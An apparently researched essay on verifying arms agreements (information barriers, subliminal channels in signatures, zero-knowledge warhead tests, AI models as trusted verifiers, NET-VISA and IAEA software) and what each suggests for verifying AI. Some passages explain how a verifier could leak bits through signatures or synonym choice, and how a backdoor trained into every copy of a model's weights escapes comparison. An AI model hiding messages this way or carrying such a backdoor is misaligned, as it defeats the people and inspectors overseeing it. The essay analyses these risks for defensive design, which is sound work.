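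On the last day the operators tested for the simplest form of this trick. They took a 1-kilogram sample with too much plutonium-240, which should fail on both mass and ratio, and measured it in open mode. They then filled in the groove and measured it again in secure mode, and the lights showed the correct result. But the operators knew which sample was inside, so they could have used a hidden switch to set the display. MacArthur and colleagues find it hard to imagine how anyone could place a known sample in such a machine without the host knowing which one it was. They mention feeding in artificial signals from an electronic generator, but this would not test the detectors.

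Since tests cannot settle the matter, each side wants to inspect the device in private. The host looks for hidden transmitters and for memory that keeps secret data, and the inspector looks for anything that could turn a red light green. Each also wants to be the last to handle the device, and slides by MacArthur and colleagues reduce the whole problem to the question "Who gets it last?" Whoever has it last could alter it after the other side has finished checking.

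When the IAEA inspects ordinary civilian plants, the inspecting side designs and builds the equipment, and the host gets a chance to certify it. For secret items, these roles are usually reversed. Luke assumes that the host will supply the device even when both sides have designed it, because the host has to meet its own safety and security rules. Since the device may have recorded secret data, the inspector can never take it home after the measurement.

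Good design can reduce the conflict. Both sides benefit from simple modules, few functions, complete documentation and a ban on "black boxes", meaning parts that only one side understands. MacArthur and colleagues reviewed a list of design principles and found that most mattered for both authentication and certification.

The two sides need different levels of confidence. A host wants to be completely sure that no secret will leak, while an inspector usually settles for "appropriate" confidence in the answer. MacArthur and colleagues argue that reciprocity limits the unfairness, and that either side can veto a design it dislikes. They also assume that both governments sincerely want the agreement to succeed, so their analysis does not cover a state that signed in order to cheat, which is the kind of state an inspector has most reason to worry about.

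### Picking units at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way for both sides to check the device. The two states design it together, and the host certifies several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy for the inspection and takes one or more others home to dismantle. The spares stay under a joint seal. The host knows it certified the copy in use, and the inspector can examine copies that have never been exposed to secret information.

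Suppose there are ten copies, the host has rigged one, and the inspector dismantles three. The rigged copy escapes dismantling 70 per cent of the time. But the host also needs that copy to be the one in use, and the chance of this is only 1 in 10. It could improve the odds by rigging more copies, at a greater risk that the inspector finds one. If the host rigs *r* copies and the inspector dismantles *k*, the chance that the inspection uses a rigged copy while every dismantled copy is clean is

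(*r* / 10) × C(10 − *r*, *k*) / C(9, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. A host that knows how many copies the inspector will dismantle can choose the best number to rig:

| Copies dismantled | Chance that a single rigged copy escapes dismantling | Best number for the host to rig | Host's chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 5 | 28% |
| 3 | 70% | 2 | 13% |
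| 5 | 50% | 1 | 10% |

Dismantling more than five copies would catch cheats more often, but only a larger batch would push the host's chance of success below 10 per cent. Repeating the inspection helps the inspector more. If the host rigs one copy in every fresh batch of ten and the inspector always dismantles three, the host has less than a 3 per cent chance of getting through ten inspections without being caught.

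All these figures assume that nobody swaps a copy after the inspector has chosen it. The chosen copy stays in the host's building, where the inspector relies on seals, cameras and guards to protect it. The inspector also has to protect the other copies on the journey home. MacArthur and colleagues warn that this can become cumbersome and expensive, and that the practical details of random selection are not well understood.

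The figures also assume that the inspector can recognise a rigged copy by taking it apart. If a tampered chip looks exactly like an untampered one, the host can put it in all ten copies and succeed every time. This limit is more serious for AI because copies of a model's weights are identical to the last digit. Comparing them would expose a substituted copy, but not a backdoor that training had put in all of them.

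### Exercises between friendly states

Britain and Norway worked together on verifying warhead dismantlement, in what Hoibraten (2011) describes as the first such project between a nuclear-armed and a non-nuclear state. They began with the task they considered easiest, following a single warhead through dismantlement. Norway could not lawfully learn how a weapon works, so the two countries designed an information barrier together and practised managed access.

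In exercises in 2008 and 2009, Norway played "Torland", an imaginary nuclear power, and Britain played "Luvania", a state without nuclear weapons that came to inspect it. In 2010 they swapped roles. Starting in Norway let the partners make mistakes in a country with no weapon secrets to lose. The 2010 exercise then subjected the procedures to the safety and security rules of a real nuclear-armed state.

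The United States and Sweden later joined the United Kingdom and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership. *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019) describes the partnership's first exercise, LETTERPRESS, as a role-played field inspection. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) reported that the four countries held it at RAF Honington, a former British nuclear weapons base.

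A larger group, the International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification, has run similar exercises. The US State Department leads it with the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. Germany and France led one exercise, NuDiVe, in which participants checked that nobody diverted nuclear material during a simulated dismantlement. The partnership ran it in 2019 and 2022, according to NTI's *Nuclear Warhead Dismantlement Exercises Build Foundation for Trust and Expertise*. NTI reports that Belgium led a separate comparison of methods for detecting nuclear material. In August 2024 Switzerland and the United States presented a review of the partnership's first decade, *International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, to the parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

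These exercises can reveal a clumsy procedure or a safety rule that keeps inspectors out. They provide much less evidence about deliberate deception, because the participants were on good terms and no real agreement depended on the result. China and Russia were observers in the partnership's first phase, from 2015 to 2017, but did not join the second, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The evidence on equipment that rivals might share still comes mainly from Los Alamos in 2000 and Sarov in 2009.

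### Why no treaty uses the equipment

None of these devices has been used routinely under a treaty, mainly for the political reason that no treaty in force required them. START I, for example, reduced the number of launchers, which inspectors could count without measuring a warhead's plutonium.

The Trilateral Initiative might have given the AVNG a use. It produced a way to verify classified plutonium and a draft legal agreement to go with it, but it ended in 2002 as the political mood changed in Washington and Moscow. The AVNG passed its tests seven years later, so technical failure cannot explain why nobody adopted it. By then, there was no inspection scheme to use it in. Luke adds that budgets and policymakers, as well as engineers, had caused the delays.

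Inspectors also faced most of the technical obstacles. Padilla writes in *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* that the main difficulty is building an electronic barrier that an inspector can authenticate. In 2012 MacArthur and colleagues knew of no comprehensive study of which tests a host could allow on site. The AVNG worked only with plutonium, so a weapon that relied on uranium would have needed another device. Some researchers have since turned to zero-knowledge methods, which aim to avoid recording secret information at all.

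If Washington and Moscow had signed a warhead treaty in 2010, they could probably have protected the host's secrets with equipment that already existed. The inspector would have had to accept more doubt, and whether to do so would have been a political decision. The doubt need not have ruled out a deal, since American officials had accepted some undetected cheating at Votkinsk.

The AVNG's history also complicates Ben Harack's case for building verification tools before states have agreed on anything. Luke thinks developing advanced information barriers without a specific agreement in mind wastes resources, because designers need to know what the agreement will measure and what harm each leak would do. He still wants each country to do a good deal of work alone before the next joint design. For AI, this suggests starting now on problems that any agreement would raise, such as how to authenticate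 a device the host has supplied, and leaving the rest until the states have agreed which questions the verifier should answer.

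## Proofs that reveal only the agreed answer

The AVNG measured secret values and then hid them, so both sides had to trust the machine. Other methods need less trust, either because the host can read everything that leaves the site or because no device records the secret.

### Messages the host can read but not forge

Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at the US Sandia National Laboratories, worked on sensors that would sit in one country and report to another, for example to check a ban on nuclear tests. Ordinary encryption would stop the host country from altering the readings, but would also prevent it from seeing what its rival's equipment was sending.

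Simmons's *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* assumes that both sides are deceitful and that the sensor works properly. It therefore deals with tampered messages but not rigged devices.

His answer, which Simmons (1985) sets out in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, uses a pair of keys. One encrypts and the other only decrypts:

1. The sensor holds the secret encryption key. The host receives the decryption key in advance.
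2. The sensor adds 16 zeros to a 48-bit reading and encrypts all 64 bits together.
3. The host decrypts the result, confirms that it contains the expected reading and nothing else, and forwards the encrypted version.
4. The inspector decrypts it and looks for the 16 zeros.

A host without the encryption key can only guess at an encrypted message, and 1 guess in 65,536 will pass the check by decrypting to something that ends in 16 zero bits. A modern computer could try that many guesses almost instantly, so a real system would need a much longer check.

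### Ten hidden bits

In 1978 the United States was considering a plan to let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them (Simmons, *The history of subliminal channels*, 1998). ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) gives more detail. Trucks would shuffle 100 missiles among the silos, sometimes carrying only a dummy. A sealed unit in each silo would transmit "missile" or "no missile", and a Soviet-built module inside it would sign the message so that the Americans could not fake it. More than 100 "missile" messages would mean a violation.

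The plan had passed expert review when Simmons noticed that the signatures could carry hidden information. In his simplest version, the module has two encryption keys instead of one, and the same decryption key works for both. The host decrypts a message, finds what it expected and forwards it. The inspector then encrypts the same message with each key to see which one the module used, and so receives one extra bit.

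Ten bits have 1,024 combinations, enough to give each of the 1,000 silos its own number. If the Soviet Union learned which 100 silos held missiles, it could aim at only those, and the shuffling would no longer protect the missiles.

Simmons called this a subliminal channel. A signature method that Taher ElGamal proposed in the 1980s shows how it works. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, but small ones will do here. Let the public numbers be 23 and 5, and let the module's secret key be 6. The public key is the remainder when 5⁶ is divided by 23, which is 8. To sign the message 9, the module picks a random number, say 7, and calculates two more:

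- *x* is the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17.
- *y* is chosen so that 6*x* + 7*y* leaves a remainder of 9, the message, when divided by 22. This gives *y* = 15, since 6 × 17 + 7 × 15 = 207.

The signature is the pair (17, 15). Anyone can check it with the public key, because 8¹⁷ × 17¹⁵ and 5⁹ both leave a remainder of 11 when divided by 23. But an inspector who also knows the secret key, 6, can recover the 7. If the module picked 7 on purpose, it has sent the inspector a hidden message. The host cannot distinguish that 7 from the random number it expects.

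The inspector does not need the secret key to read the hidden message. A module could keep trying random numbers until the last ten bits of a signature matched the message. This takes about a thousand tries, according to *The Newton Channel* by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, which notes that a missile sensor could have given away its location this way.

Some of the history is uncertain, though the mathematics does not depend on it. ScienceBlogs reports a reader's objection that the SALT II treaty did not limit the United States to 100 Minuteman missiles, as the story claims, and that Simmons may have confused the Minuteman with the later MX missile. The plan seems to have ended because of its cost rather than the flaw.

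The National Security Agency reportedly thought the trick worked in theory but would be easy to prevent. Yet in 1988 the cryptographer Yvo Desmedt still called the problem unsolved. His solution, in *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, gives the host a more active role. The sensor proves that a message is genuine by answering random questions from the inspector. The host sits between them and multiplies the sensor's numbers by random numbers of its own. This scrambles anything hidden in them, but the equations the inspector checks still hold. A sensor could still send one bit by deliberately failing the check, but the host would notice. The timing of messages can also carry information, and the host must block that separately.

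An AI verifier that writes prose has the same freedom as Simmons's module each time it chooses between two synonyms. A host could copy Desmedt's idea and use its own software to reword the report before it leaves. But rewording can change the meaning, so the inspector would have reason to object.

### Comparing warheads without recording their design

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Suppose you want to prove that you can colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbours match, without showing the colouring. You swap the three colours at random, paint the map and cover every country. I choose one border, and you uncover the countries on either side. I see two different colours but learn nothing about the rest of the map, because you swap the colours again before the next round.

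If you were lying, at least one border would have the same colour on both sides. On a map with 100 borders, I would have at least a 1 in 100 chance of finding one in each round. After 1,000 rounds, you would have at most about a 1 in 23,000 chance of going undetected.

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston applied this idea to physical objects. Their inspector checks whether an item matches a template, which is a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. A neutron beam passes through each object, and detectors behind it count the neutrons that get through. The pattern of counts would reveal the warhead's design, so the host first loads each detector with a secret number of counts.

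Suppose the two sides agree that every detector should finish with a count of about 10,000. If the host expects 3,000 neutrons at one position, it preloads that detector with about 7,000 counts. It preloads about 9,500 in a detector behind a thicker part of the warhead, where it expects only 500 neutrons. If the item matches, every detector reads about 10,000 and the inspector sees a blank picture.

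Neutrons arrive at random, so a count of 10,000 typically varies by about 100, its square root. The preloaded counts must vary randomly in the same way. If the host always loaded exactly 7,000 and 9,500, the readings would vary by about 55 at the first position and 22 at the second, and an inspector who repeated the measurement could work out the secret counts from the variation.

Now suppose the host has removed some metal from the item, so that 3,400 neutrons get through at the first position. The detector there reads about 10,400, which exceeds the target by four times the normal variation. If only 3,100 got through, the reading of 10,100 would look like ordinary noise. Measuring for four times as long would double the difference relative to the noise, so the inspector could detect smaller changes.

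The host might try to cheat by preloading 6,600 to suit the altered item. To prevent this, the host must prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set goes behind the template and which behind the item. Detectors loaded for a fake will give the wrong total on the template. A host that prepares one set for each object has a one in two chance of being caught in each round, and less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting through ten rounds undetected.

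Sébastien Philippe and colleagues tested the method in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016). They used blocks of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead, and detectors in which neutrons produce visible bubbles in a gel. The system could detect whether two arrangements of blocks matched. The detectors contain no electronics, and so no software that could be rigged. A detector that has given the expected reading contains no secret, so the inspector could in principle take it home, which was impossible with the AVNG. The host still has to guard the preloaded detectors before the test, because anyone who read their counts could work out the warhead's pattern.

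The readings keep the warhead's design secret only if the inspected item matches the template. If an honest host places an item slightly off centre, or if two genuine warheads differ slightly, the readings will show where the item and template differ. The inspector must also be sure that the template is genuine, because a host that supplied a fake template and identical fake warheads would pass every round. One remedy is to let the inspector choose the template at random from missiles in service, where any fake would leave the host with one fewer working weapon.

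### Replacing the go-between with mathematics

Secure multi-party computation lets several parties calculate a result from their private data without showing the data to anyone. It could do part of a broker's job without a broker. Suppose that in a border dispute, one state would give up at most *a* square kilometres and the other would accept no fewer than *b*. The two states could compute whether *a* is at least *b* without revealing either number.

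A common technique is the garbled circuit, which Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues (2025) describe in *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible*. The first state writes the comparison as a network of simple logical steps, encrypts the table of possible results for each step, and sends the encrypted network to the second state along with its own encrypted number. The second state obtains the keys that match its number through a procedure that hides from the first state which keys it received. It then works through the network without learning any of the intermediate values, and the first state supplies the key to the final answer.

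This leaves no go-between to bribe or bug. But either state can still bluff by entering false numbers. This weakness is more serious in verification, because a host could run the calculation correctly on forged records. Harack suggests that equipment should produce a cryptographic commitment, a kind of fingerprint that identifies data without revealing them, while the original computation is running. The host could not then substitute other data when the inspector asked for a check. The inspector would still need to trust the equipment that made the fingerprint and to know that no other computers were running elsewhere.

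These methods also require a question that someone can write as a computation, such as whether a set of chips performed more than 10²⁶ operations in March. They cannot establish whether a laboratory is preparing to build a banned weapon, because the answer depends on what a mass of emails, plans and purchase orders mean when read together.

A language model can attempt the second question, and since a model is a long calculation, cryptographic methods can in principle run one on private data. For now, this is too slow to be practical. Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, cite a system that takes about five minutes to produce each token, roughly a short word, with a model of 7 billion weights. At that speed, a 500-word report would take more than two days to write. Even with a much faster system, a proof would show only that the agreed model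 had answered "compliant", not that the answer was right.

### A model as the trusted party

Shumailov and colleagues at Google and Google DeepMind propose using an AI model as the trusted third party. The parties agree on a model, a prompt and strict limits on the model's inputs and outputs. In one of their examples, a regulator wants to know whether a company stores passwords safely. The model reads the company's code and database and may answer only YES or NO.

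They make three main assumptions:

- The model is stateless, meaning that it keeps nothing from one use to the next.
- The system enforces fixed rules about where information can go, and everyone can verify that it is running the agreed model, prompt and limits.
- The model is capable of the task and trustworthy. Someone has already checked it for known flaws and backdoors.

As a physical example, they imagine a model built into a chip. The parties compare X-ray images of the chip with its blueprints and place it in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. The model can answer only with a number from 1 to 10, and the parties cut the power to wipe its memory.

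By the paper's own account, all three properties are only partly achievable. The secure modes of the Nvidia chips then in use could not guarantee statelessness, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on between uses. A full check of the software would also require openly available weights, which would let a host test its forgeries in advance.

Restricting a model's output limits leaks more reliably than instructing the model not to reveal secrets. But a thousand YES-or-NO answers can still reveal a thousand bits, and a stateless model cannot detect when a series of harmless questions adds up to a secret, so a person or system outside the model has to keep count of the answers. A stateless auditor also couldn't compare this year's archive with last year's unless the host submitted both.

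The greatest loss is certainty about the answer. Anyone can calculate the chance that a cheat escapes detection in the map-colouring proof, but the parties can only estimate a model's error rate from tests. Shumailov and colleagues doubt that this gap can close completely, because ordinary language is too imprecise to define one correct answer to every question. Two states could agree on the prompt and still disagree about what "endanger" means in it.

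They also tried a task that cryptography handles well. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash a thousand small networks, each with a proposed three-colouring, and asked whether each colouring was valid. It was right 35 per cent of the time and recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings. That was a small model from 2024, so its score is weak evidence about current models. A few lines of ordinary code can do the same job without error, and the model succeeded more often when it wrote such code than when it answered directly.

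### A working version

Duddu and He built a system of this kind in 2026, running three open models of 7 to 9 billion weights each inside secure hardware. They trained the models to resist requests for protected details. Another model then checked each answer and rewrote any that seemed to leak those details. They also made every answer take the same time, because the length of a reply can reveal information.

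In one test, a party asked questions about another party's private document. When the questions were designed to extract protected words, models without defences revealed some of those words in 57 to 100 per cent of answers. With both defences, the rate fell to about 1 per cent, or up to 3 per cent if paraphrases and hints are counted as leaks. Accuracy on the task fell only slightly.

Duddu and He call the remaining leakage negligible, which may be fair for a business. A state would have to consider how the risk grows with repeated questions. If each answer independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking, the probability of at least one leak in 100 answers is about 63 per cent.

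The true leak rate might also be higher than the tests suggest. Duddu and He used Qwen3-8B, a small Chinese model, both to catch leaks during operation and to judge afterwards whether paraphrased secrets had escaped, so it could easily miss the same hint twice. They also told the system in advance which words to protect, but in a ministry's archive the most damaging secret might be a conclusion that no single document states.

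Their design also depends on every party trusting the chipmaker, and it does not cover attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use. Harack thinks this kind of secure hardware is probably good enough for commercial AI. He points to a demonstration in which the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected code together and ran it on one another's private data. But he would not rely on such hardware to protect state secrets if the United States or China made a serious effort to break it.

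Rival states might do better to use a model only where they need one. Shumailov and colleagues suggest that a model could turn a loosely worded task into a precise computation, which cryptography would then carry out. To verify a limit on AI training, the model could write the code that adds up chip records, and experts from both states could read every line before either side ran it on secret data. The model would not need to see the records, and both sides would be able to see an error in its code.

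## Machine learning already used in nuclear monitoring

Rival states already share some analytical software. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) looks for signs of nuclear explosions, and the IAEA monitors civilian nuclear material. Both use machine learning, and the United States, Russia and China take part in both. In each body, software narrows down what analysts need to review, and governments decide whether a state has broken its obligations.

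### Finding explosions among earthquakes

A 1996 treaty bans all nuclear explosions, including the underground tests that the 1963 treaty left out. It cannot take effect until 44 named states have ratified it, and some have not. Until then, a preparatory commission runs the monitoring network. According to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), 293 of the network's 321 planned stations were certified at the end of 2025. The stations detect ground vibrations, underwater sound, infrasound (sound too low for people to hear) and radioactive particles and gases.

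Earthquakes, mining blasts and storms also set off the instruments, so a computer has to work out which signals at different stations came from the same event. Software at each station marks a detection whenever the signal rises above a threshold. The older program, Global Association, then uses rules of thumb to group detections from many stations into events. It can go wrong when noise causes a false detection or a station misses a real wave.

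NET-VISA, which Nimar Arora, Stuart Russell and Erik Sudderth developed, starts from the other end, with a probability model of how events cause detections:

1. The model gives each place on Earth a probability of producing an event, based largely on where past events occurred.
2. For any supposed event, it predicts when the waves should reach each station, with a margin for error.
3. It estimates the chance that each station will detect those waves, given the event's size and distance. A station's failure to detect anything therefore counts as evidence too.
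4. It also estimates how often noise causes a false detection at each station.
5. The program then searches for the set of events that best explains all the detections. It adds, removes or moves one event at a time and keeps each change that makes the whole explanation more probable.

Suppose each of five stations has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an event of a certain size. Four of them register a signal at the predicted time and the fifth does not. If there was an event, the chance of this pattern is 0.8⁴ × 0.2, or about 8 per cent. If there was no event, and each station has a 1 per cent chance of a false detection in those few seconds, the chance is about 1 in 100 million. The pattern is therefore about 8 million times as likely with an event as without one.

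Whether the program reports an event still depends on the place. In an earthquake zone, where the chance of such an event at that moment might be 1 in a million, the odds are about 8 to 1 in favour of an event. In a quiet region, where the chance might be 1 in 100 million, they are about 12 to 1 against. A detection at the fifth station would change the odds in the quiet region to about 33 to 1 in favour.

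A state planning a secret test might choose a quiet region for this reason. Designers can limit the danger by giving every place some minimum probability, and an analyst can add an event the program left out. The version the states approved uses what CTBTO calls "long term priors", so they accepted these starting probabilities as part of it.

*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60 per cent fewer events than the older program, Global Association, and located events more accurately. The figure appears in research on a successor to NET-VISA, not in an outside audit, and it covers events of every kind, nearly all of them natural.

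### Fifteen years to approval

Arora and his colleagues first published NET-VISA in 2010, and by 2017 there was a proposal to put it into regular use. In 2025, after experts on seismic and sound data had heard six presentations on the plan, the commission's working group on verification agreed to use NET-VISA's list of events as the starting point for human analysts. The CTBTO gives no date for the switch.

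The analysts correct NET-VISA's list and publish the result as the Reviewed Event Bulletin. Authorised users will also be able to see the uncorrected list, so any government can compare the two. NET-VISA's list gives each event's time, place and size, but does not classify it as an earthquake or a nuclear test.

NET-VISA processes infrasound and underwater sound as well as seismic signals. The organisation also released new infrasound processing software in 2025, with a simpler interface for analysts. Its recent work on radioactive gases concerns xenon, which can leak from an underground explosion and drift for thousands of kilometres. Some kinds of radioactive xenon emit an electron and a gamma ray almost simultaneously, so detectors can remove much of the background by counting only such pairs. The organisation updated its software for these detectors in 2025.

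Nuclear reactors and medical isotope factories also release xenon, and the normal background level varies widely from place to place. CTBTO has been measuring this background level with mobile equipment at three sites in Japan, and it has improved the software that estimates where an air sample came from. It describes these changes as better measurement and analysis, and uses the term "machine learning" for NET-VISA.

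### States receive the data and judge for themselves

The CTBTO gives member states the station data as well as its own analysis, "for their assessment", and the treaty leaves them to decide what an event was. A government that distrusts the CTBTO's bulletin can do its own analysis with software the organisation supplies. The package for radioactivity data includes the same version of the main analysis program that the organisation's analysts use.

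Member states also supply some of the software. The United States contributed a new interface for analysts, and 25 national data centres gave feedback on it during testing. Independent checking still takes skilled staff, which many states lack. Since 2022 the organisation has helped 17 states set up or revive their national data centres. But a small new centre will probably rely on the organisation for most of its analysis.

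### Cameras in nuclear plants

Machine learning has most clearly saved the IAEA work in reviewing surveillance images. Cameras in nuclear plants record what happens between inspections, and inspectors later check the footage for undeclared movement of material.

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, has built a tool that sorts nuclear safeguards surveillance images by relevance. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes how the tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest, because plants differ too much for one model to serve them all. A general vision model, already trained on other images, turns each surveillance image into a list of numbers. Inspectors label some images as relevant or irrelevant, and a small classifier learns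 to separate the two. To save time, the system requests labels for the images that would improve the classifier most and applies each label to similar images.

Inspectors from Euratom, the European Union's nuclear safeguards system, are now introducing the tool. In the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the developer reports that the tool reduced the number of events needing close manual review over six months from 700 to 11, while still finding everything that mattered.

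The saving is easier to establish than the claim that the software missed nothing important. To confirm that claim, someone would have to review the 689 events the software set aside. Even then, ordinary footage probably contains no attempt to steal or divert material, so the review would mainly show that the software recognises routine activity, such as moving a fuel container. A plant operator who meant to cheat would try to make the theft look like something inspectors had labelled irrelevant. Euratom's work among EU members also involves much less hostility than inspections between rivals would.

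IAEA staff co-wrote the paper on the tool, and the agency has been looking at similar methods for years. A working group studied AI for video surveillance and spent reactor fuel, which inspectors can check by its gamma rays or the blue glow it produces under water. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) lists accuracy and false alarms as problems for both uses. AI sometimes matched traditional instruments on spent fuel, but it did not perform well enough to work autonomously.

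In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna. One of their suggestions, in the IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, was to explore models that handle both images and text for detecting unexpected movements. Such a model might need few labelled examples, which would help with anomalies that inspectors have never seen. But harmless surprises, such as a repair crew arriving on an odd day, can also trigger an alert.

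### Satellite images and 140 million documents

The IAEA also looks for undeclared facilities. *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024) reports that the agency applies machine learning to satellite images and publications to check whether states' declarations are complete. Other IAEA software helps judge whether documents are relevant and classify them (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024, *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges in the Collection*). The agency's Collaborative Analysis Platform then helps analysts combine information from many sources. Iancu, Wilson and Erlendsson, who work with the platform, describe using more than a billion records to build a structured picture of a state's nuclear activities and compare it with what the state has declared.

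IAEA (2018) reported collecting 140 million open-source items a year, up from tens of thousands. No staff could read them all. Suppose 1 item in 100,000 is relevant, or 1,400 a year. A filter that catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly passes only 1 in 1,000 of the others would send analysts about 141,000 items a year. Fewer than 1 in 100 of those would be relevant, and the filter would miss 70 relevant items.

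The Vienna workshop recommended that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite images, to find out how models perform under safeguards conditions. For text, it discussed systems that retrieve documents and cite them in their answers, so that an analyst can check the source. But it warned that language models would keep producing plausible false answers, and that smaller, more transparent models are sometimes better for a specific task.

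According to the IAEA workshop report, AI can help sort information and review footage, but it cannot replace analysts and inspectors "nor recommend safeguards conclusions". Safeguards conclusions are the agency's findings on whether nuclear material remains in peaceful use. The report summarises expert advice and is not binding. Language models have improved a great deal since January 2025, so false answers may now be less of an obstacle, but the report's call for humans to control the findings would apply even to an accurate model.

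### MOSAIC and Palantir

The best-known dispute over IAEA software concerns MOSAIC, a programme that modernised the agency's safeguards computers between 2015 and 2018. It cost €41 million, employed 150 in-house staff and produced more than 20 applications, according to the IAEA. Much of the programme was mundane work, such as digitising old inspection records and processing states' declarations. Abazi and Coyne (2018), in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)*, explain that MOSAIC replaced 20-year-old mainframe technology.

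Bloomberg's *Peter Thiel in Eye of Iran Storm as Deadline Looms for Trump* (2018), citing agency documents and officials, reported that a Palantir tool was at the "analytical core" of MOSAIC. Palantir, which the agency's announcement does not mention, is an American company that began with CIA funding and sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces. Its tool mapped links between people, places and nuclear material, and helped the agency plan and justify unscheduled inspections. The agency had made 60 such inspections in Iran since the nuclear deal took effect in 2016.

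Bloomberg's sources were already worried about errors and independence. Andreas Persbo, who ran the verification group Vertic, warned that feeding a false assumption into such a system without a proper caveat could mean "convincing yourself that shadows are real". Israel had just announced that it had taken 55,000 files from Tehran, and Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group feared that even a little false information could set off needless inspections and wreck the Iran nuclear deal. Russia's envoy said the IAEA's growing powers were justified only if its work stayed objective and clear to member states. An IAEA spokesman replied that the agency's data-mining ran in a secure environment and within its existing legal powers.

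In June 2025 the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution against Iran, and Israel attacked the next day. Several writers then claimed that Palantir's software had steered the agency's findings. A Ron Paul Institute article says the basis for the resolution reportedly came from IAEA software rather than Western intelligence services. Klarenberg (2025), in *The IAEA's MOSAIC weapon*, presents MOSAIC as a tool of espionage. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025), an opinion essay by a former IAEA legal officer, says more cautiously that Palantir "apparently" played a role in a report on Iran. Byline Times (2026) writes that MOSAIC flagged an apparent surge in enriched uranium between 6 and 12 June, and that this reportedly formed the basis of Israel's intelligence.

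These accounts do not establish that the software decided anything. They hedge the crucial point with words such as "reportedly" and "apparently", and some basic details are wrong or inconsistent. Klarenberg says Palantir created MOSAIC, but the IAEA's own staff built most of the programme. Some accounts attach the figure of "$50 million" to a Palantir system or contract, but it seems to be the cost of the whole programme, which World Nuclear News' *IAEA completes revamp of IT system* gives as €41 million, or $48 million. The Ron Paul Institute article dates the resolution to 12 June, while a newsletter it quotes, in the copy on Transcend, gives 6 June. The newsletter also accepts that Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium had been growing for months, which inspectors can establish by measuring the material, without predictive software.

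The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, answered the critics at a press conference in New York in October 2025. The National (2025) quotes him as "vigorously" rejecting the accusation that the agency had aided the attacks. Citizen Portal's AI-written summary, *Grossi* (2025), reports that he also denied that the agency blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform" and said that AI filters and orders information, while inspectors draw the conclusions.

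Grossi's denial can be true even if the software has considerable influence. If the software helps choose which sites inspectors visit, it affects what they find, even though they write every conclusion themselves. The 2018 reporting is evidence of this kind of influence. Outsiders cannot tell how much influence the software had in 2025 without records of what it flagged and how staff responded.

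The Board's member states still judge compliance. On 9 September 2026 they voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the UN Security Council, according to Shafaq News' *Tehran* (2026). Satellite images showed new activity at a tunnel complex that inspectors had been unable to enter. Iran accused the agency of turning technical reports into a justification for war, a charge it could also make against reports written without AI.

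### Would states accept an AI whose own findings count?

The approval of NET-VISA shows that a body that includes rival states can agree on a particular probabilistic program, after enough tests and a very long wait. But CTBTO members gave up little by agreeing, because they keep the station data, their own analysts and the final decision, so they need not rely on a bad bulletin. By contrast, states would use a shared AI verifier precisely because the host will not show its rival the underlying data.

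The IAEA is closer to a shared verifier. It holds confidential information about states, so other governments cannot repeat its analysis. This may help explain why the Palantir tool aroused such suspicion. Palantir's ties to one government added to the problem, and member states had no obvious way to check whether those ties had affected the results.

Inspectorates have nevertheless given software more authority than "human review" suggests. When a program sets aside 689 of 700 camera events, its selection in practice determines which events inspectors examine closely. Inspectors will soon notice a false alarm, but they may never discover that an event was wrongly discarded. Routine random checks of discarded events would reduce this risk, though they might easily miss a single diversion among thousands of ordinary events.

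States' acceptance of a filter is therefore only weak evidence that they would accept an AI whose finding of "compliant" or "not compliant" carried weight by itself. Letting an alert from shared software trigger an inspection automatically would be stronger evidence, but neither the CTBTO nor the IAEA has such a rule.

NET-VISA could still show how trust might grow. Governments will be able to compare its uncorrected list with the analysts' bulletin and count how often the analysts overrule it. If corrections became rare over several years, states might agree to give the program's output more weight. But almost all of that record would concern earthquakes, so it would provide much less evidence about how the program would handle a test that a state had tried to hide.

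## Crypto AG and the neutral supplier that served one side

A government that doubts the CTBTO's software can analyse the same data itself. Governments that bought cipher machines from Crypto AG, a company in neutral Switzerland, depended much more on the supplier. From 1970 the CIA and the BND, West Germany's foreign intelligence service, secretly owned the company. It sold most customers machines whose messages the two agencies could read.

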